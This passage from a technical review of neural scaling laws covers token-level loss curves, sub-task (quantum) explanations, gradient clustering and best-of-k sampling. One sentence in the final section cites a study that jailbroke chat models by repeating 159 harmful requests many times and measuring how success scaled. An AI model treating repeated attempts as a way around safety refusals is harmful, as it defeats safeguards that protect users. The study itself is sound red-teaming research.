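They propose that all current language models share the same exponents, and that the data and architectural details change only the constants c_t, c_m and c_ℓ. They call this "universality", a term from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents. The hypothesis fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models, but they say it needs further testing.

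The formula leads to the usual scaling laws. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12 · m² · ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the gap falls as N^(−1/3). If each training step uses new data, the amount of data D grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps t, and α_D is also 1/3. Computation is proportional to N · D. When it is split optimally between them, the gap falls as the inverse sixth root of computation, so cutting the gap to a tenth takes a million times as much computation.

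The hypothesis also conflicts with the quantization model on whether repeating data helps. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits pre-training more than the amount of unique text does, so repeating data could help once the data are diverse enough. In the quantization model, a network can't learn a quantum from too few different examples, however often they are repeated.

Liu and Gore accept that exponents can depend on the data under other conditions. They suggest that theories based on data structure apply early in training, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat and softmax is almost linear. They cite a calculation from the statistics of language that gives α_D between 0.14 and 0.19, which they say agrees with early training, whereas the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. They also expect that other sets of fixed exponents exist, and cite as preliminary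 evidence *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), by Chen and co-workers, on how superposition affects training over time. The original superposition theory explained only the effect of width, and Liu and colleagues considered training time too hard to treat without fully solving their model.

The experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues are a problem for the hypothesis. Their networks for bigrams and real text had the same design and depth, so a fixed width exponent should give the same α_N for both, but the measured values were 0.98 for bigrams and 0.50 for real text. The data exponents, 0.55 and 0.41 respectively, were also above the predicted 1/3. However, Liu and Gore's formula applies only to large, well-trained models, and these networks had two layers and a context of 50 tokens, so the results may lie outside its range. The random graph is easier to reconcile with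 the theory. All neighbors of a node are exactly equally likely and all other nodes are impossible, so there are none of the near-ties that produce the t^(−1/3) law.

A heavy tail of sub-tasks could also break the universality in large models. If quanta have Zipf frequencies, their part of the gap falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). When α is below 0.5, this is slower than D^(−1/3), so their part would eventually dominate regardless of how softmax behaves. The exponents can therefore be fixed only if language has no such tail or the tail's contribution is still too small to notice.

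Changing the frequencies of sub-tasks in the training data would test this directly. Under universality, the loss curve should move up or down but keep its slope, while in the quantization model the slope should change. In toy experiments, Liu and colleagues' one-layer network kept its exponent of 1/3 when they gave the data power-law structure, but the exponents on multitask sparse parity changed with α. Parity networks first have to discover which bits matter, and each puzzle has one certain answer, so near-ties don't occur. Language requires discovery and also contains many near-ties, so we can't tell from either result how a language model would behave.

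## Language model loss, token by token

Researchers can split a language model's average loss into its losses on single tokens, even though ordinary text has no labeled sub-tasks. They run the same passages through many versions of a model that differ in size or training length, and plot each token's loss separately. If the sub-task explanation is right, many of these curves should drop within a short range of model size or training length, at different points for different tokens.

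### Where the loss sits

Michaud and colleagues did this with seven models from Pythia, a family of transformers that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. The seven had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. Michaud and colleagues recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of test text. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model didn't fit the curve, so they left it out of this measurement.

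The most common loss on a single token was close to zero. Models predicted more tokens almost perfectly as they got larger and as training went on. These tokens add very little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 6.9 nats (probabilities of roughly 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000). One token at 5 nats adds as much to the average as 500 tokens at 0.01. Some of this loss is irreducible, but the loss on a single token doesn't show how much.

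In the simplest version of the quantization model, the losses would form two groups, one for tokens whose quantum the network has learned and one for the rest. Losses on parity puzzles do form two groups, near 0 and 0.69 nats, but the Pythia losses did not.

This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation. A network that can't yet use the context can guess from each word's overall frequency, which gives a loss of 3 nats for a word that makes up 5 percent of the text and 13.8 nats for one that makes up a millionth. Once the network can use the context, the loss depends on how many continuations remain reasonable. Because the loss starts and finishes at so many different levels, sudden drops could produce the observed spread as easily as gradual ones.

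### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. Some curves dropped at one size, as expected for monogenic tokens. Most dropped at several sizes, which would make those tokens polygenic, with each quantum lowering the loss a little. For example, after "the capital of Australia is", a small network might predict only some noun phrase, a larger one a city, a still larger one an Australian city, and the largest Canberra.

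The idea that a token depends on some unknown number of quanta can fit any falling curve. Suppose the loss on a token falls evenly from 6 nats to 2 over the seven models. Six quanta could explain this, one for each step up in size, but so could 60 smaller quanta or a gradual process with no quanta at all. Each model is on average 2.6 times the size of the one before, which is too large a gap to distinguish these cases. By contrast, the claim that a token is monogenic could be proved wrong, because only a sharp drop fits it.

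The polygenic account can be tested if several tokens share a quantum, because part of their loss should then fall at the same time. Kangaslahti and colleagues found such changes in language models by splitting the loss according to the directions in which the weights move. Groups of tokens with smooth ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes in the split curves, at different points in training. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves instead, they saw sudden changes only very early in training.

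Polygenic tokens should look like this, but some of the changes partly cancelled. One group contained noun phrases that rename something, as in "my brother, a dentist", and another contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Along one direction, one group's loss rose when the other's fell, and the decreases were generally larger than the increases. A sudden drop in one part of the loss therefore doesn't always lower the total by the same amount.

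### Drops that recur from run to run

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on a million tokens through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly during training. These changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run, so they were not just random noise.

The same records also show gradual learning. Chang and colleagues describe models that first learn short word sequences, then gradually refine their predictions for the rarer ones. The models also forgot some tokens after learning them, especially infrequent ones.

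Models can get worse at predicting some tokens before they get better. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examines tokens whose perplexity (e raised to the loss) rises after the first tenth of training in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their perplexity also rises in larger models, and in the largest, with 175 billion parameters, it later falls again. A sub-task that a network learns once and keeps can't produce such a curve. The rises aren't random, because the curves of different models almost coincide when plotted against each model's overall perplexity. So how well a model predicted these tokens depended mainly on how good it was overall, regardless of its size.

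### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues tested whether drops in loss on individual tokens can account for the whole scaling curve. They used over 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

| What varied | Model | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 3 |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
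| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

The largest models were therefore trained on only a thirtieth of the data used in the longest run. Many of the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the researchers measured size by computation per token, which varied twelvefold. For the second and third comparisons, they tuned the training settings for each budget and used the best results, as is usual in work on scaling laws.

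Let x stand for steps, data or model size. They described the loss on token i with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss_i(x) ≈ c_i + Δ_i · [1 − σ(λ_i · (x − t_i))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss starts at c_i + Δ_i and ends at c_i. The midpoint t_i is the learning time, Δ_i is the size of the drop, and λ_i is its sharpness. The loss goes from 10 to 90 percent of the drop as x increases by 4.4/λ_i. The fit allows a negative Δ_i for tokens whose loss rises.

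The next step is to look at how fast the loss falls. For a single token, the rate is near zero, rises to a peak at t_i and returns to zero. Wang and his co-workers call this bump a learning pulse. They moved all the pulses to the same center and averaged them to get a shared pulse g. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, which gave the learning-time spectrum p(t). If every token has roughly the same pulse, the rate at which the average loss falls is

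−dL/dx ≈ ∫ p(t) · g(x − t) dt.

This operation is a convolution. It places a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time, scales each copy by the share of tokens with that learning time, and adds them up.

The calculated rate closely matched the measured one for steps, data and model size. In all three cases, the spectrum had a heavy tail that roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. When the researchers sorted the tokens from the long run into 40 groups by learning time, the groups' average pulses looked alike.

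Further checks gave similar results. A 19-million-parameter transformer without experts, trained on 3 billion tokens, gave an R² of 0.955 to 0.988 (1 would be a perfect match) for four combinations of training data and method of splitting text into tokens. Across seven kinds of text, the median drop stayed within 5 percent of the overall median and the median sharpness within 16 percent. The average pulses also had nearly identical shapes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All sigmoids have pulses of the same shape apart from height and width, so averages over many tokens tend to look alike.

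The loss curves of individual tokens count against some of the rival explanations. If the loss on a token stays flat for the first half of training and then reaches a new plateau before the end, the drop takes less than a doubling of training time. Single components in the spectral account and near-ties in the softmax account improve far more slowly, so neither could produce such a curve on its own. Wang and colleagues show 50 tokens whose losses drop quickly, at times spread throughout training. But they chose these tokens for their clear signal, so we can't tell from them what share of all tokens behave this way.

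### A spectrum that nearly restates the loss curve

A power law in the learning times sounds like an explanation of the power law in the loss. Most of it follows from the loss curve itself:

1. If drops are short, the tokens that improve at x are those with learning times close to x. The loss then falls at a rate of about Δ · p(x), where Δ is the average drop.
2. If the loss follows L∞ + A · x^(−α), it falls at the rate α · A · x^(−(1+α)).
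3. If the average drop is the same at every learning time, p(x) must therefore be proportional to x^(−(1+α)).

For α = 0.35, the model would learn 22 percent fewer tokens with each doubling of training than with the doubling before. This figure follows from the average loss and the assumptions about the drops, so calculating it doesn't require data on individual tokens.

Those assumptions are the new information, and either could have been false. Tokens might have improved slowly throughout training, or late drops in loss might have been much larger than early ones, as in the version of the quantization model where rare tokens start from a worse guess. The similar pulses are evidence against both.

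The median drop in loss was 0.815. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a drop of this size multiplies the probability of the correct token by only about 2.3. A model that has "learned" a token in this sense is often still far from mastering it and can improve on it further. The result resembles the other variant of the quantization model, in which each quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor.

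The formula uses one pulse width for all learning times, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier models. In the model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that takes nine times as long to learn also has a drop that lasts nine times as long, so late pulses should be much wider than early ones. A constant width fits better with the Domino model of Liu and colleagues, where a network learns skills one after another in equal amounts of time. Measuring how the width of individual drops changes with learning time would help decide between the two models.

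### What sets the learning times

If the spectrum nearly restates the loss curve, explaining scaling requires explaining why tokens have these learning times. Wang and colleagues compared groups of tokens and found that, on average, models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. Models learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual knowledge, and then reasoning, questions and answers, and code. Average learning times also increased with the amount of context a prediction needed, measured as the shortest context that gave 90 percent of full-context performance.

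These comparisons are consistent with both main versions of the sub-task explanation, since rare tokens and tokens with distant dependencies are both learned late. But they compare averages, and don't show how much of the variation between tokens frequency and context each explain, or whether the two together would produce a power law with the right exponent.

The researchers propose a reason for the heavy tail. Language has patterns at many levels, from word pairs to long arguments. At each successive level, there are more possible patterns, each pattern is rarer, and each takes longer to learn. Each of these three quantities changes by its own constant factor from one level to the next. A network learns a token once it has learned all the patterns the token requires.

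This argument leaves out a condition. It counts patterns, which are more numerous at each higher level, so most patterns would be learned late. The measured spectrum counts tokens, most of which are learned early. To get from patterns to tokens, we have to weight each pattern by how often it occurs in the text. The share of tokens then shrinks from level to level only if patterns become rarer faster than they become more numerous. Suppose each level has ten times as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern is 20 times rarer and takes ten times as long to learn. The share of tokens then halves with every tenfold increase in learning time, as in the ladder that gave an exponent of 0.30. If patterns were only five times rarer, the share would double instead, and there would be no power-law decline. The researchers did not measure any of these three factors, so the argument shows how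 a suitable spectrum could arise but doesn't predict one.

The experiments on Mano, a set of artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty depends on length, were more controlled. When all ten lengths were equally common, the network still learned short problems first, so difficulty alone can set the order. The average loss then fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The researchers also trained a second network on a mixture with many more short problems. For the 5,955 test problems that both networks learned during the measured period, the orders in which the two networks learned them had a correlation of 0.87. Long problems were never more common than short ones in either mixture, so this comparison can't show whether frequency or difficulty has more influence when the harder problems are more common.

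Frequency also matters. In another experiment, the researchers resumed training at an intermediate point and moved 10 percentage points of the mixture from problems the network had already learned to problems it was about to learn. The network reached a target loss 2.3 times faster when the change came a quarter of the way through training, 3.4 times faster at halfway and 5.6 times faster at three quarters. Individual drops came earlier but were no steeper. Adding problems that the network would normally learn much later made little difference within the 10,000 steps tested, perhaps because they required skills it still lacked or simply more time.

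### How much the sigmoid assumes

A sigmoid gives each token a single learning time, even if the token's loss falls in several stages. Suppose the loss on a token drops by equal amounts at steps 2,000 and 3,000 of a 5,000-step run and is flat in between. The best-fitting sigmoid slopes down between the two drops, with its midpoint at step 2,500, when the network is learning nothing about the token. If one drop is much larger than the other, the midpoint lies close to the larger one, and the smaller one has little effect on the fit. The fit is even worse for a token whose loss rises and then falls.

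Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the dominant change from noisy curves and do not claim that it describes learning exactly. The average of the fitted curves matched the measured loss. It would not have matched if the fits shared a bias, such as being too high at the same point in training for most tokens. But errors cancel in the average when fits are too high for some tokens and too low for others, so the average could match even if the loss on many tokens changes in two or three steps. On Mano, they observed that single curves could look different while the average pulse stayed stable.

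*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports rather different results. It trained OLMo-2 language models on several amounts of data and recorded the loss on each token. The curves for individual tokens were often noisy and had no obvious shared shape, though power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed a power law only when taken over enough tokens, and the fit improved quickly with more tokens.

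This conflicts with the claim by Wang and his co-workers, based on looking at representative curves, that the losses of single tokens don't follow power laws. Part of the disagreement may come from noise, since a sigmoid and a power law can both fit a noisy downward curve reasonably well. A fair test would fit a sigmoid, a power law, and a curve that allows two steps to the early and middle parts of the same loss curves, then check which best predicts the rest. Other researchers can run this test because Wang's group has released the loss curves of a million tokens.

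If many tokens do have gradual loss curves, some of the total power law could come from gradual improvement on individual tokens instead of from the spread of learning times. But power-law fits to single tokens don't refute the sub-task explanation, because a polygenic token whose quanta have widely spread learning times would itself roughly follow a power law. This brings back the problem that calling a token polygenic can explain almost any loss curve.

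### Gains that cancel

Rising losses on some tokens also cancel falling losses on others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that early in training, language models' loss abruptly begins to fall more slowly. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve is two nearly straight pieces, the second less steep. They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which the gradients from different examples come to point in opposite directions, so improving the loss on some examples worsens it on others.

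The slope of the average loss then depends on how many tokens the model learns and on how much of that progress is canceled by rising losses on other tokens. For example, if rising losses cancel 80 percent of the improvement, a model has to gain 5 nats on some tokens to lower the total by 1 nat. Larger models reached a lower loss before the slowdown and improved faster after it. Scale may therefore help partly by reducing interference between examples, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and not only by making room for more sub-tasks.

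The learning-time calculation can include rising losses, because the sigmoid fits allow them. But the learning times and the rises are measured inputs to the calculation, so interference during training could be affecting both. Consistency between runs doesn't rule this out, because the same data and training method could produce the same interference every time.

### Choosing training text by learning time

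Wang and colleagues also used learning times to change a language model's training on real text. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion randomly chosen tokens. They couldn't add or remove single tokens, because a model has to process a passage as a whole, so they ranked passages by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800 and divided the ranking into ten groups. They then resumed training at step 2,000 with more text from the highest-ranked groups and less from the lowest.

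The loss on ordinary validation text fell 11 percent faster with the altered training mixture than with the original, so the learning times held usable information about what the model was ready to learn. The loss also fell faster on the altered mixture itself, even though that mixture had a higher estimated irreducible loss.

A second experiment weakens the case that this gain comes from stepwise learning. The researchers fitted a power law to the loss on each whole passage and used it to predict how much the model would improve on that passage next. After the first 1,000 steps of a new run, they kept shifting the mixture toward the passages with the largest predicted improvement. The model reached given levels of validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained on the unchanged mixture.

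Fitting power laws to passages is compatible with sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens, because a passage averages over many tokens learned at different times. But the second method gave about the same benefit without using sigmoids or token learning times. Any method that finds text on which the loss is about to fall should help, whether the loss falls suddenly or gradually. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that models benefit from different passages at different points in training, but much weaker evidence that they learn individual tokens suddenly.

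## Looking for the pieces inside trained networks

A learning time marks when a model improved on a token but doesn't identify what the model learned, and two tokens can share a learning time for unrelated reasons. Several groups have therefore looked for the sub-tasks in a network's weights or with tests written in advance. With a list of sub-tasks and their frequencies, researchers could calculate the scaling exponent and compare it with the measured one.

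### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the weights that matter for predicting them. The gradient of the loss on a token is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the effect that a small change in each weight would have on that loss. If a network uses the same internal machinery for two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

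1. **Choose the tokens.** They took 10,000 tokens of test text that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 90 percent). They expected such tokens to be monogenic more often than others. They left out tokens that the model could copy from a repeated three-token phrase, because these were very common and the method had trouble grouping them.
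2. **Compute the gradients.** Each token gets one gradient, scaled to a length of 1.
3. **Compare them.** The angle between two gradients gives a similarity between 0 and 1. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 50 million pairs.
4. **Form groups.** Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, divides the tokens into a preset number of groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups. With 400 groups, the average group has 25 tokens.

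Many but not all of the groups made sense. Most consisted of a single repeated token, usually in contexts where the same rule predicts it, but one contained different numbers that each continued a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the groups included "time" after "Once upon a", commas after phrases such as "One day", and opening quotation marks.

The method examines only a fully trained model, so finding sensible groups doesn't show that the model learned each one suddenly. It also puts every token in exactly one group, which assumes that all tokens are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic".

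### A slope of −1.24

If the groups are quanta with Zipf frequencies, a graph of group size against rank should be a straight line with slope −(1+α) on logarithmic axes. For the Pythia models, α = 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues didn't know how many groups to use, so they tried many numbers and measured the slope of the curves' shared outer edge. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that this was very roughly compatible with the theory.

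The researchers tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. Gradients from the same puzzle were more similar on average than gradients from different puzzles, but the method returned a slope of about −1.1. In language, where the expected slope was −1.08, that result would have looked almost exactly right.

They also generated artificial gradients for 1,000 sub-tasks by scattering random points around a center for each one, with enough noise to make the curves resemble Pythia's. The estimated slope increased with the true one but was off by about 0.2.

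An error of 0.2 is large here because α is only the small amount by which the slope's magnitude exceeds 1. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 means an α between 0.04 and 0.44. In the quantization model, cutting the loss gap to a tenth would then take between about 190 and 10^25 times the parameters. The measurement is also too imprecise to distinguish between published exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.348 for Chinchilla, which implies a slope of −1.35, closer than −1.08 to the measured −1.24.

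The sample was also too small for this range of ranks. If the model had learned exactly 1,000 quanta with the expected frequencies, the 100th would account for about 12 of the 10,000 tokens. The 1,000th would account for about one, which spectral clustering could hardly recover as a group.

Even an exact slope would be hard to interpret. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law with a slope near −1, and most of the groups consist of one repeated token, so group sizes might have a similar slope whether or not quanta exist. Choosing only well-predicted tokens also removes nearly everything that contributes to the loss. The groups therefore contain only sub-tasks the model has already learned, although the scaling exponent depends on the ones it hasn't. The result suggests that some groups are much larger than others, but it is very weak evidence for the predicted exponent.

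### Better groups

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped 780,000 tokens by a different measure of similarity. They made small random changes to the weights of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and recorded how the loss on each token varied with the changes in each attention head. Tokens with similar patterns across all heads formed 510 groups.

These groups separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark formatting fall into different groups, as do decimal points and periods that end sentences. Half of the groups matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The groups also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one small model.

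It is less clear that each group is one sub-task. Opening brackets after a function name, as in "p(n)", are spread over three groups, and the method gives no way to tell whether they are one skill or three. Gordon and colleagues explain the groups by splitting the statistics of text into components, much as the spectral account splits data into directions. Every token involves a mixture of components, and a group can form where one dominates. A network that learns all its components gradually can therefore still have recognizable groups.

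Their group sizes wouldn't show how often each group occurs in natural text either, because they took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text regardless of how common each kind is.

### Splitting the loss by direction

A token that depends on several skills should belong to several groups. Kangaslahti and colleagues allow for this by dividing each change in a token's loss among directions in the space of all weights. Between two saved versions of a network, movement along a direction contributes approximately

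(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it),

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 units along each of two directions. If the loss on a token has a slope of −3 nats per unit along the first and +1 along the second, the contributions are −0.3 and +0.1 nats. An ordinary loss curve shows only the total of −0.2.

Adding up the contributions over training gives one curve per token for each direction. The researchers then grouped the curves separately for each direction, so a token could belong to different groups along different directions. They chose directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at various points in training, and kept only those along which the average loss fell overall.

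In three-digit addition, 97 percent of the answers in the best group of split curves involved a carry, compared with 51 percent in the best group of ordinary loss curves. Adding two random digits produces a carry 45 percent of the time. The 97 percent is the best result from 50 directions, but the next two were 95 and 90 percent, so it wasn't a single lucky group.

Sudden gains also occurred while the average loss curve was flat. The average loss on addition had leveled off by step 1,000, but 36 percent of the groups of split curves had their main breakthrough after that, compared with none of the groups of ordinary loss curves.

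This percentage depends heavily on the method. The researchers define a breakthrough as the point where a curve's slope changes fastest. Every curve has such a point, even a gentle one, so the test measures when a breakthrough happens but not how sudden it is. With random directions, the best group was still 90 percent carries, but only 3 percent of groups had late breakthroughs. Carrying therefore shows up in almost any set of directions, but the number of hidden breakthroughs depends partly on how the researchers chose the directions.

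Some of the shared timing also arises by construction, because the distance moved along a direction is the same for every token and a burst of movement changes many curves at once. The match with carrying is therefore stronger evidence than the timing.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe with simple grammatical labels, such as words that follow a punctuation mark. They note that this labeling misses skills that aren't grammatical.

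The method can't reveal a heavy tail of rare skills. A group had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 test tokens, so a skill used on fewer than 2.4 percent of tokens could not form a group. If quanta had the frequencies that Pythia's exponent of 0.083 implies, only about the three most common would reach that threshold.

### Tasks written in advance

Another approach is to list the skills first and then check when models acquire them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string, changing "run" to "running", translating a word and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chain such steps, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backward ("olleh").

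The researchers tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They examined a saved version of each model roughly every 20 billion training tokens, up to a trillion. They counted a task as learned at the first version that got at least 80 percent of answers correct. The models learned copying first, then other simple string operations, then factual knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning.

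This order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over the 45 pairs and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, even though Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal with an emphasis on code. If frequency alone determined the order, such different training data should have changed it more, unless each task was about equally common in both datasets. Nobody counted how often the training data required each task, so this is only a hint that difficulty also matters.

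Two choices raised the correlations. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place, so tasks too hard for every model made the orders look more alike. The researchers also used a fixed threshold to decide when a model had learned a task. When they instead used half or 80 percent of the model's own best score on that task, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and the lowest was about 0.08.

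They argue that a fixed threshold is better, because a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still unable to do the task. This is reasonable, but comparing the two definitions also helps show whether models learn a task suddenly. If a score jumped from zero to nearly perfect, both definitions would give almost the same learning time. The two times can differ widely only for tasks on which models improve gradually, have irregular scores or never do well.

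In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three cases before both. Those three cases all involved giving a first letter. The component version of that task uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words, so the component may have been the harder task.

This is weaker support for a hierarchy of skills than it appears. "No earlier" includes ties, which are likely when the saved versions are so far apart, and a composite that a model never learns can't come before its components. The scoring also favors the expected order. If a task has two steps with independent errors, a model needs 89 percent accuracy on each to get 80 percent of the answers right. Composites would therefore tend to emerge later even if every step improved smoothly and the model never built one skill on another.

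The researchers also compared tasks by averaging each model's internal activity over the prompts it answered correctly for each task. They then used the training curves of tasks with similar averages to predict the curve of a composite task they had left out. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error increased in every model when they used only simple tasks to make the prediction, so composites share something that their components don't capture. The method needs correct answers from the model, so it can't predict an ability that the model doesn't have yet.

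### Rebuilding a network from on-off parts

Minniti and colleagues define a quantum more strictly, as a reusable computation that a network acquires in one sudden change and that each input either requires or doesn't. They looked for these quanta in a small transformer that turns digits into English number names, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". It had about 29,000 parameters and learned from 300 examples.

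Their method uses the whole course of training:

1. For every output word and every stretch of training, they calculated how much the updates for the full training set should have lowered the loss on that word through each layer. This gave a table for each layer, with a row for each word and a column for each stretch of training.
2. They approximated each table as a sum of components. Each component combines a set of words, which are either in or out, with a curve showing when the network improved on them.
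3. They stopped adding components when the next one would explain less than 3 percent of the table's variation. This left 13 components.
4. They trained a replacement network to imitate the transformer at 200 points in training. It consists of parts that switch on for the chosen sets of words and pass messages to one another.

The replacement used 36 percent as many parameters and chose the same next word as the transformer 85 percent of the time. But small differences add up over a whole number name, and the replacement named 46 percent of new numbers correctly, compared with 70 percent for the transformer.

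With the on-off rule, the components explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in the tables on new examples, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the same number of components without the rule. One reason is that about a fifth of the effects, by size, were negative, which means an update for the full training set made the predictions of some words worse. Components that can only help can't represent this. Strictly discrete units therefore describe a good part of how this transformer learned, but far from all of it, even on a task that a short program can solve.

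Rarer components tended to be learned later, as did components whose updates involved more of the network. This agrees with their rule for learning times, but they treat it as a consistency check because the amount of the network involved is only a rough measure of a component's difficulty.

They also deleted four selected messages between parts, which lowered the replacement's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points. Swapping those messages for matched ones lowered it by 2.5 points. The replacement therefore uses these connections, but the experiment doesn't show that the original transformer has them. We also don't know whether a second training run would produce the same units.

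The researchers' failure to find a reusable unit for handling zeros may be more revealing, since the transformer made its largest errors on numbers such as 3002, which have zeros between other digits. They then wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta and trained a network with that structure. When they used that network's internal signals as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer, accuracy rose from 85 to 95 percent overall, and from 62 to 89 percent on numbers with zeros in the middle. A transformer can thus benefit from being taught in pieces, but this does not show that it learns in those pieces by itself. The researchers left training with shuffled targets for future work; it would test whether the particular pieces matter.

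### Four meanings of "piece"

| Study | A piece is | Can a prediction involve several? | Frequencies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | a group of tokens with similar gradients | no | slope −1.24, expected −1.08 |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | a group of tokens whose loss changes together along one direction | yes | none for rare skills |
| *What do Language Models Learn and When?* | a task that researchers wrote | yes, in composites | none |
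| Minniti and colleagues | a set of predictions that improve on a shared schedule | yes | for up to 22 components |

The pieces in the four rows aren't necessarily the same. Capitalizing a word is one task in the third study, but it could involve many groups of gradients. A group of gradients could also combine several of the directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues separate. The number of pieces also depends on settings the researchers choose. Michaud and colleagues set the number of groups to 400, and Minniti and colleagues got 22 components instead of 13 when they lowered the stopping threshold from 3 percent to 1 percent.

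These choices matter for scaling because they can change the distribution of frequencies. The slope stays the same if every piece is divided into the same number of equal parts, but it becomes shallower if common pieces are divided more finely than rare ones. This may be why gradient clustering gave a slope of −1.1 instead of −1.4 for the parity puzzles.

So far, none of these methods has produced a frequency distribution that predicts how a language model's loss scales. Gradient clustering is the only one researchers have tried for this, and its error is too large. The 22 components from number naming have frequencies, but there are too few of them to form a long tail.

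A better test would use two models of different sizes. Researchers could find the pieces in the larger model, count how often ordinary text requires each one, and use the counts to predict which pieces the smaller model lacks and how much loss this causes. The smaller model's remaining loss depends on the sub-tasks it hasn't learned, and the larger model would contain some of them. The method would also have to find pieces that occur once in a million tokens, so a sample of 10,000 tokens would be far too small.

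## Easy and hard test questions

Test questions are already separate, so researchers don't have to search a network for sub-tasks. They can also measure how hard a question is for a particular model by asking the model thousands of times and counting the correct answers. The answers vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

### Many attempts by one model

Brown and colleagues had Pythia models attempt 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Hughes and colleagues tried to "jailbreak" chat models, or get them to comply with 159 harmful requests they should refuse. Both groups counted a problem or request as a success if any of k attempts succeeded. As k grew, the negative logarithm of the average success rate usually fell as a power law, a · k^(−b), and Schaeffer and colleagues explained why.

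The trained model's weights don't change between attempts, so the law describes the gain from more attempts, not from more parameters, data or training.

A single problem cannot produce a power law. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. For example, if p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about 0.1 percent of the time. Once failures are rare, the negative logarithm of the success rate over k attempts is almost equal to this failure rate, so it falls exponentially too.

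The average failure rate behaves differently because success probabilities vary so much between problems. On a problem with p = 0.0001, the model still has about a 90 percent chance of failing all of its first 1,000 attempts. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below it. If the density of problems with success probability p is C · p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate falls as C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), by the general mixture formula with p as the rate and k as the effort.

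The measured success probabilities clustered near zero roughly as required. The table gives the fitted exponents for three of the seven Pythia models, with the average success rates calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Exponent b | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.4% | 74% |
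| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

The smallest model needs about 36 times as many attempts to halve the negative logarithm of its success rate, and the largest needs 6.5 times as many. Larger models have a lighter tail of nearly impossible problems, but the theory takes each model's distribution of difficulty as given and doesn't predict how it changes with size.

The formula also applies only when k is large enough for failures to be rare. The smallest model still fails on about three quarters of the problems after 10,000 attempts, so its straight line depends on the shape of the whole distribution, not just the tail.

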